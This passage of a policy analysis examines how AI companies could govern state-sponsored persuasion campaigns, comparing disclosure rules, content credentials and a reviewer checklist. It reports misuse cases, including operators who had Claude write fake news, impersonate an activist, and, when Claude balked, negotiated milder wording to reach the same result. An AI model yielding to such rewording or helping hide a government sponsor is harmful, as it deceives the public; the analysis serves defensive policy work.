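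Secrecy makes any broader exception hard to defend. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that OpenAI could clarify its position only by releasing the contract. He was talking about surveillance, but his complaint applies more strongly to propaganda, which the company's summary doesn't even mention. Suppliers may not see much of how their tools are used either. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

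When hidden campaigns come to light, the sponsor's rivals benefit. The Philippine health department sought an investigation after the Reuters report, according to The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024). A former presidential spokesman later described a document in which the Pentagon admitted spreading propaganda against Sinovac, Interaksyon reported in *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). La Tilde carried a small disclosure, but that did not spare the Pentagon an embarrassing exposé. Two days after Biddle's article on the site, Villar (2026) retold the story in *Pentágono promueve web y contenido con IA para impulsar intervenciones* for teleSUR, a broadcaster that Venezuela's government helped to found.

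The supplier would share the damage. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns, and readers take those reports seriously because they assume the companies would object to anyone doing the same. If one of them were found to have written fake local news for an American military command, every government it had accused could dismiss its findings as partisan. Critics can already point to Google's 2025 contract, which has the company brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics.

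The United States can also put far more pressure on these companies than other customers can. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the supply chain label and with the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to serve national defence. A foreign ministry can only complain if a company closes its account. A company that decides case by case will therefore tend to yield to its own government, and a public rule that covers every customer would be easier to uphold.

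A company may still choose its customers. Anthropic can sell to the US State Department and refuse China's foreign ministry while keeping its policy on propaganda consistent, as long as it lets neither conceal its role by publishing through a fake newspaper. The policy becomes inconsistent when a contract allows one government to deceive civilians in a way that would get another government's account closed.

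### Who would check

In August 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the official bodies that oversee national security work (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). It will also test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind decisions made with AI, and it wants government use of AI to be traceable. The overseers, not OpenAI, would keep control of the evidence and findings, which only authorised officials could see.

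Such records would help an inspector general a great deal, because every influence programme already has to specify its attribution and the inspector could compare that entry with what the model wrote. If the plan required posts to carry the government's name and the logs contained posts by invented Filipinos, the breach would be obvious. If the plan called for unsigned posts, though, the inspector would find only that everyone had followed it.

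The Information Professionals Association's summary, *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*, says RAND also wants central oversight of AI purchases for influence work, mainly for efficiency and a unified effort. These overseers would check whether the department was buying duplicate systems, but would have no particular reason to ask what a reader in Manila could see.

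The AI company can ask that question itself before it signs, by requesting each programme's attribution entry, as a bank asks where a customer's money comes from. It could then decline programmes that hide the government's role from civilians. It could also publish a list of the usage rules that its government contracts have lifted, without naming the agencies or operations. Outsiders could then see whether the ban on hidden sponsors applies to the company's most powerful customer. The list would reveal nothing about any particular campaign, though a classified customer might still object to it.

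## Rules for partly disclosed campaigns

An AI company can ask a government customer how it will sign each campaign, but ordinary customers seldom explain this much. Many campaigns also fall between a ministry signing its own video and a ministry inventing a newspaper. For example, an embassy might pay a real professor to put his name on its article, or a state broadcaster might crop its logo out of a clip. In both cases, someone who looked hard enough could trace the material to the government, but most of the audience won't try.

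Five different rules could cover such campaigns. Each appears here as a sentence that a company could put in its usage policy.

- Rule A, hidden sponsors: You may not use our models for a campaign that hides or falsifies the government behind it.
- Rule B, all state persuasion: You may not use our models to persuade the public for a government or with a government's money.
- Rule C, fakery: You may not use our models to present falsehoods as fact, impersonate anyone or run fake accounts, whoever you work for.
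- Rule D, outlet grades: Government bodies may use our models to persuade the public, media that a government controls may do so if every item names that government, and organisations that hide their government backing may not.
- Rule E, lasting notice: Anything you make with our models for a government, with its money or from its material must name that government in the content itself, and you may not remove such a notice.

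Anthropic's clause on concealed sponsorship is much like Rule A, but it also covers private sponsors. OpenAI's ban on campaigning is closest to Rule B, and several companies' bans on impersonation and fake accounts resemble Rule C. Rule D borrows from the EU diplomatic service's four grades of outlet, and Rule E extends the label that the EU requires on political advertisements.

### Seven cases

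In all seven cases the facts are accurate, no vote is due, and the AI company does business in the customer's country.

1. A foreign ministry posts a video about a border dispute, with its name on screen.
2. A state broadcaster cuts a forty-second clip for a social media account that sounds like a travel magazine. Neither the clip nor the account shows the broadcaster's name.
3. A public relations firm writes opinion articles for an embassy. Retired academics who agree with the articles sign them, and the newspapers and their readers don't learn of the embassy's part.
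4. A government pays a dozen video makers to praise its new dam. They use their own words and don't mention the money.
5. A cultural institute translates leaflets about its country's history and language. Its government funds it, and its name, which includes the country's, is on the back.
6. Journalists who fled a dictatorship run a radio station that broadcasts home. They choose the stories, and a friendly state secretly pays most of the bills.
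7. A small news site with a real editor has a model rewrite a foreign state agency's articles and drops the credit. Nobody pays it to do so.

In the table, "needs name" means the company should help once the government's name appears with the message. The "best result" column is a judgement, explained below.

| Case | Best result | A: hidden sponsors | B: all state persuasion | C: fakery | D: outlet grades | E: lasting notice |
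|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's signed video | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Broadcaster's unsigned clip | Needs name | Unclear | Refuse | Allow | Needs name | Needs name |
| Embassy's opinion articles | Needs name | Needs name | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Needs name |
| Silent influencers | Needs name | Needs name | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Needs name |
| Institute's leaflets | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Unclear | Needs name |
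| Exile radio station | Allow, with a partial notice | Needs name | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Needs name |
| Uncredited reprints | Needs name | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Needs name |

### Where each rule goes wrong

The ban on all state persuasion works worst. A company that followed it would have to refuse a signed vaccination appeal, as well as the ministry's signed video and the institute's leaflets, neither of which misleads anybody. Yet it would allow the uncredited reprints, because no government ordered or paid for them. The ban also rewards customers who lie about their employer.

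A milder version could follow OpenAI's help page on campaigning, which restricts every user, not only official campaigns, so users gain nothing by hiding who employs them. If a company treated governments the way OpenAI treats campaigns, an embassy could have a model polish the ambassador's speech but not turn it into five hundred posts. One advantage is that reviewers can judge scale from the requests alone. But a dozen articles by a dozen academics would stay under any sensible limit and might well matter more than the posts.

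A rule that bans only fakery permits all seven cases. The influencers are real people with real accounts, and leaving out a payment isn't a false statement. The academics agreed to sign the embassy's articles, so the firm isn't impersonating them. Armstrong Williams's paid commentary would also pass. A reviewer could call the reprints a falsehood because readers will assume the site did its own reporting, but that would stretch a rule about facts to cover sources. Still, of the five rules, only this one and a total ban would stop the ministry's signed atrocity story.

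Grading outlets works for the broadcaster, which may publish its clip once it adds the government's name. It doesn't work for the embassy's articles or the influencers. The client in both cases is a government body, which is allowed to persuade the public, and the grades don't cover the private people who deliver its message. Grading also misses the reprints because the site that publishes them, like most of the channels the EU service tracks, isn't on any list of state outlets.

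Public broadcasters are hard to classify too. IPTC, a news industry standards body, is building a list of verified news publishers whose first participants include the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada. The list can help confirm that a clip came from the BBC, but it doesn't settle whether a publicly funded broadcaster counts as state-controlled. Twitter got that question badly wrong when it labeled NPR.

The ban on hidden sponsors works for the embassy and the influencers, where somebody chose to keep the payment quiet. For the broadcaster's clip, a reviewer has to work out whether an editor hid the logo or just cropped the picture to fit a phone. The rule fails for the reprints because the foreign agency paid the site nothing and may never have heard of it, so the site has no sponsor to hide. "Malaysia Pulse" may also have had no sponsor, but it used invented reporters, which gave investigators a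 separate reason to object.

Only the lasting notice rule covers the reprints, because it applies to a government's material as well as its money. It also requires a line on the institute's leaflets that readers hardly need. That is a minor drawback, but the rule's treatment of the exile station is a serious mistake.

Radio Free Europe's experience suggests that most listeners would stay if a station broadcasting into a dictatorship named its funder. But naming the funder could endanger listeners and the staff's relatives, because the dictatorship could accuse them of working for that particular foreign power. A reasonable compromise is for the station to publish a partial notice, such as "a foreign government helps to pay for this station", and give the funder's name to the AI company in confidence. If even that is too dangerous, the company could let the station say nothing about its funding,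 provided that an outside press freedom group vouches for the journalists' independence and the station never denies the funding. The compromise is acceptable only if the journalists choose the stories. If the funder approves the scripts, the station is a front and should name its funder publicly.

### Keeping the name on

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1410* (2025) already sets out how political advertisements should be labelled in each medium. The label must stay in place when other people share the advertisement. In a video, the sponsor's name must be visible throughout. On radio, a speaker reads the label in a formal tone, without background sound, at the beginning or the end. Printed labels normally go in a single box. A label does not comply if an average person would easily overlook it.

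An AI company could have its models follow these formats by default whenever a customer has declared a government sponsor. It should drop the option of reading the label at the end, since warnings that come after a message seem to fade faster than the message. The company could also keep a fuller record elsewhere. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* describes a public repository for online advertisements, opened as a pilot on 12 October 2026, that lists who paid for each advertisement, how much they spent and where the funding came from.

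Platforms are a weak point in disclosure. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* describes a test in which the publication posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. If sponsor notices survived each posting at the same rate, independently, only about one in nine would survive two postings. This is only an illustration, because a sponsor's name in the image itself is harder to lose than hidden data about AI.

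A second audit, in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found improvement on every platform except Instagram. Some of the failures had simple causes. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's AI tool that Instagram recognised, because they weren't reading the data field that Meta used.

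Readers can also lose track of a state source when chatbots summarise state media without credit. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the US Federal Trade Commission in July to encourage AI companies to label answers that rely on "adversarial state-controlled information sources". Such a label would identify the source alongside the claim. But it would leave out friendly governments' broadcasters, which readers have just as much interest in knowing about.

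### What content credentials can carry

Content Credentials, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is the most developed technical proposal for a notice that travels with a file. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record, called a manifest, that describes where the file came from and how people changed it. The signature lets software detect later tampering.

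That signature identifies the device or software, not the people using it. For names, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers organisations to a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, whose *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets a named person or organisation state its role in a file. One suggested role is for a party that "has supported or sponsored the creation of" the file. A file can carry several names, so the broadcaster's clip could list the broadcaster as publisher and a ministry as sponsor, in a form that software can read.

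This is close to what a lasting notice needs, but it has serious gaps.

The role is optional, and the party fills it in itself. Yakoa (2025), a company that proposed additions to the specification, argued that such self-certified statements deserve only limited trust. A false identity can also carry a valid signature. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, anyone can create some of the identifiers that the system accepts, so software has to check issuers against a list of trusted ones. Something like the International Burke Institute could easily sign as itself.

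The C2PA record is also easy to lose. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip it out. A reviewer can therefore infer nothing from a missing credential, though one that is present is still informative. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that even when the record is intact, C2PA guarantees detection of changes only to the record and certain parts of the file.

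A lost record might be recovered through an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound that carries an identifying number. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), recommends linking the signed record to such a watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also pairs the two, because a watermark holds little information but may last long enough to lead back to a fuller record stored elsewhere. If someone screen-recorded the ministry's video and posted it without credit, the watermark could still lead to the ministry's name. This would work only if the AI company kept the record and the platform checked for the watermark.

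Text is much harder to label. Young and colleagues note that signed records work only in formats such as PDF and Office documents, and that paraphrasing defeats text watermarks. Operators in the published cases mostly asked for text. The notice on an article or a tweet has to be in ordinary words, and the company's best protection is to refuse when a customer asks a model to remove it. The company often has that chance, because operators such as those behind "Malaysia Pulse" used the model to remove the credit.

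New laws will make companies build part of this system anyway. California's SB 942 and the EU AI Act require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to *AI Identity* (2026), and a U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), would require a conspicuous label. All three cover whether AI made the content, not who sponsored it. A company that already attaches a record to every video could add the sponsor's name at little extra cost.

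Keeping names attached to content can put some people at risk. *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, introduces the group's study of how governments and others could abuse content credentials to expose people and control expression. It lists journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among those most at risk. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a warning from the study that checking a file can also leave a record of the viewer.

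A sponsor notice should therefore name governments and organisations, never individual staff. According to WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, C2PA's principles bar its specifications from requiring identity and let publishers remove sensitive information as long as later users learn that something is missing. An exile station's file could then show that the station has a sponsor but has withheld the name.

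DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* describes a debate about whether to go further and allow names that change after publication or that only some audiences can see. The station could then reveal its funder once the danger had passed. An intelligence service would find that feature just as useful, so a company should accept withheld names only after its own check.

### A test for reviewers

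No single rule in the table is good enough, but a reviewer can combine them. The test below mainly requires a lasting notice and also bans fakery. How strict it is depends on the campaign's scale and target.

| Question | Evidence the reviewer needs | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Contracts, the client's name, company records, remarks in the prompts | Ask the customer to declare the sponsor, and limit the account until it does |
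| What does the audience learn where it meets the message? | The finished item, or a mock-up with the notice in place | Add the notice to every draft, and refuse if the customer wants it out |
| Is anything faked? | Bylines, photographs, accounts, letterheads, the names of other outlets | Ask for proof that the named person or body agreed, and refuse until it arrives |
| Does the customer know that a claim is false? | The model's warnings and the customer's replies, the customer's own files | Ask for a source, and refuse serious accusations that have none |
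| How large is the campaign? | Numbers of items, accounts and languages, and any link to posting tools | Limit the volume until the customer has named the sponsor and shown the notice |
| Is the target an election or a named person? | Election dates, names in the prompts, files on individuals | Refuse until a senior reviewer has checked the other answers |

EU advertising law is a useful model for the question about payment. According to the German law firm Heuking (2025), sponsors must tell the advertising service who they are, how they finance the advertisement, whom it targets and why, and must correct mistakes at once. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes that the sponsor is responsible for the accuracy of what it declares. If an AI company collected a similar declaration, a false one would be enough to justify a ban, without proof that a state directed the work. An unwitting customer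 who gave an honest but wrong answer should get a chance to correct it.

GAO's question about the target audience settles what the notice has to do, which is why the reviewer asks to see the finished item.

Clear fakery ends the review, even if the faker has a good cause. Anthropic found that operators aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition had told an AI agent to read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy his style, and hold live conversations with his contacts in his name.

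The hardest thing to prove is that a customer knows a claim is false. One man in rural Bangladesh left clear evidence that he did. He ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which had Claude write invented stories in favour of the Awami League, the party that lost power there in 2024, and he wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". He used 29 accounts in rotation, and Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid him. Most customers leave no such evidence, so the better clue is how they respond when the model flags a claim as unverified. An honest press officer supplies a source or softens the sentence, while the operator in the Russian newsroom case told Claude to present everything as confirmed.

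A missing source doesn't show that a claim is false, so the reviewer should ask for one before refusing. But the reviewer should also read the earlier requests, not just the latest one. When Claude balked at parts of the Malaysian operation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same result.

A signed campaign isn't wrong just because it is large, but outsiders can't respond to personalised messages they never see. Above some volume, the company could therefore require the ministry to publish all its personalised messages, or the instructions it gives a chatbot.

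Companies need to decide faster around elections, because a correction after the vote is little use. Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election in late 2024 after intelligence reports alleged Russian involvement in a social media effort for a little-known candidate (Euronews, 2025). Shortly before a vote, a company should refuse a foreign government's unsigned material without waiting for an explanation. It could also follow the EU and refuse foreign governments' signed material about the vote in the three months before it. The European Commission runs a public portal of member states' election dates, so reviewers can quickly check the timing of votes in those countries.

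Accusations against named people need a similar restriction even when a ministry signs them. A signature doesn't protect the person accused, as in the case of the aid consultant whose photograph the Central African radio station published.

The four responses (ask, limit, refuse and ban) suit different levels of evidence. Anthropic's policy already allows a similar graduated approach, since the company may warn a customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or end its access. Providers should ban customers for fakery, a false declaration, or returning under another account.

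The public relations firm declares the embassy as its client, and the model ends the first draft with "The embassy commissioned this article". When the firm asks for a version without that sentence, the reviewer refuses and asks how readers will learn of the embassy's role. The work can go ahead if the firm shows that the newspaper will disclose that role below the academic's name. If the firm instead opens a new account and says it has no client, it loses both accounts.

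### The cost of mistakes

How sure a reviewer should be before closing an account depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the account belongs to a covert campaign, *M* the harm of leaving such an account open, and *W* the harm of closing an honest customer's account. Closing the account does less expected harm than leaving it open when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

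If a wrongful closure does four times as much harm as a covert account, the reviewer should be more than 80% sure that an account is covert before closing it. Questioning an honest customer does far less harm. If it does only a tenth as much harm as a covert account, the same formula gives a threshold of about 9%. These weights are invented, and the 9% is too low because a liar can answer the question and carry on. But the gap explains why a reviewer should question a customer on much weaker evidence than a ban requires. The harms also differ too much between customers for one threshold to suit them all.

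Wrongly refusing a diplomat's request is mostly an inconvenience, though it falls hardest on small embassies that can't afford translators. It can be dangerous when an embassy needs to warn its citizens about a flood in three languages and can't wait two days for a reviewer. Signed, factual messages from a verified embassy should go through without review, and the company can check a sample afterwards. The opposite mistake is helping an embassy publish through academics who don't disclose its role, which leads readers to treat a government's case as independent opinion. When a newspaper finds out, honest embassies and honest academics will both have a harder time.

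Delaying a public health warning can kill people. The unsigned cholera warning is the strongest case for an exception, though the US military's campaign against the Sinovac vaccine is the strongest reason not to grant one on the customer's word alone. A company could waive the notice if an independent body, such as the World Health Organization or a medical charity working in the area, confirms the medical facts. The waiver should last a few weeks, and the ministry should disclose what it did when it ends. Some true warnings would still fail this test, because a closed province may have no independent body to confirm them. A senior reviewer who refuses such a warning should know that refusing may do more harm than approving it.

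Dissident media have the most to lose from a mistaken ban, since a small exile newsroom may depend on one translation tool and have no lawyer to appeal. Asking about their funding can also hurt them. If an AI company collects an exile station's bank records, the dictatorship's hackers can steal them or a court can demand them. A press freedom group that already knows the journalists could check the funding instead, and the company would need to store only the result.

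Wrongly trusting a supposed exile outlet also puts people at risk, because a security service could set one up to see who writes in. Genuine exiles can also endanger their own audience. The operators who impersonated the activist also sorted people inside Iran by city, occupation and arrest history. A company that helped them because they opposed a dictatorship would have helped build a list that the dictatorship would want.
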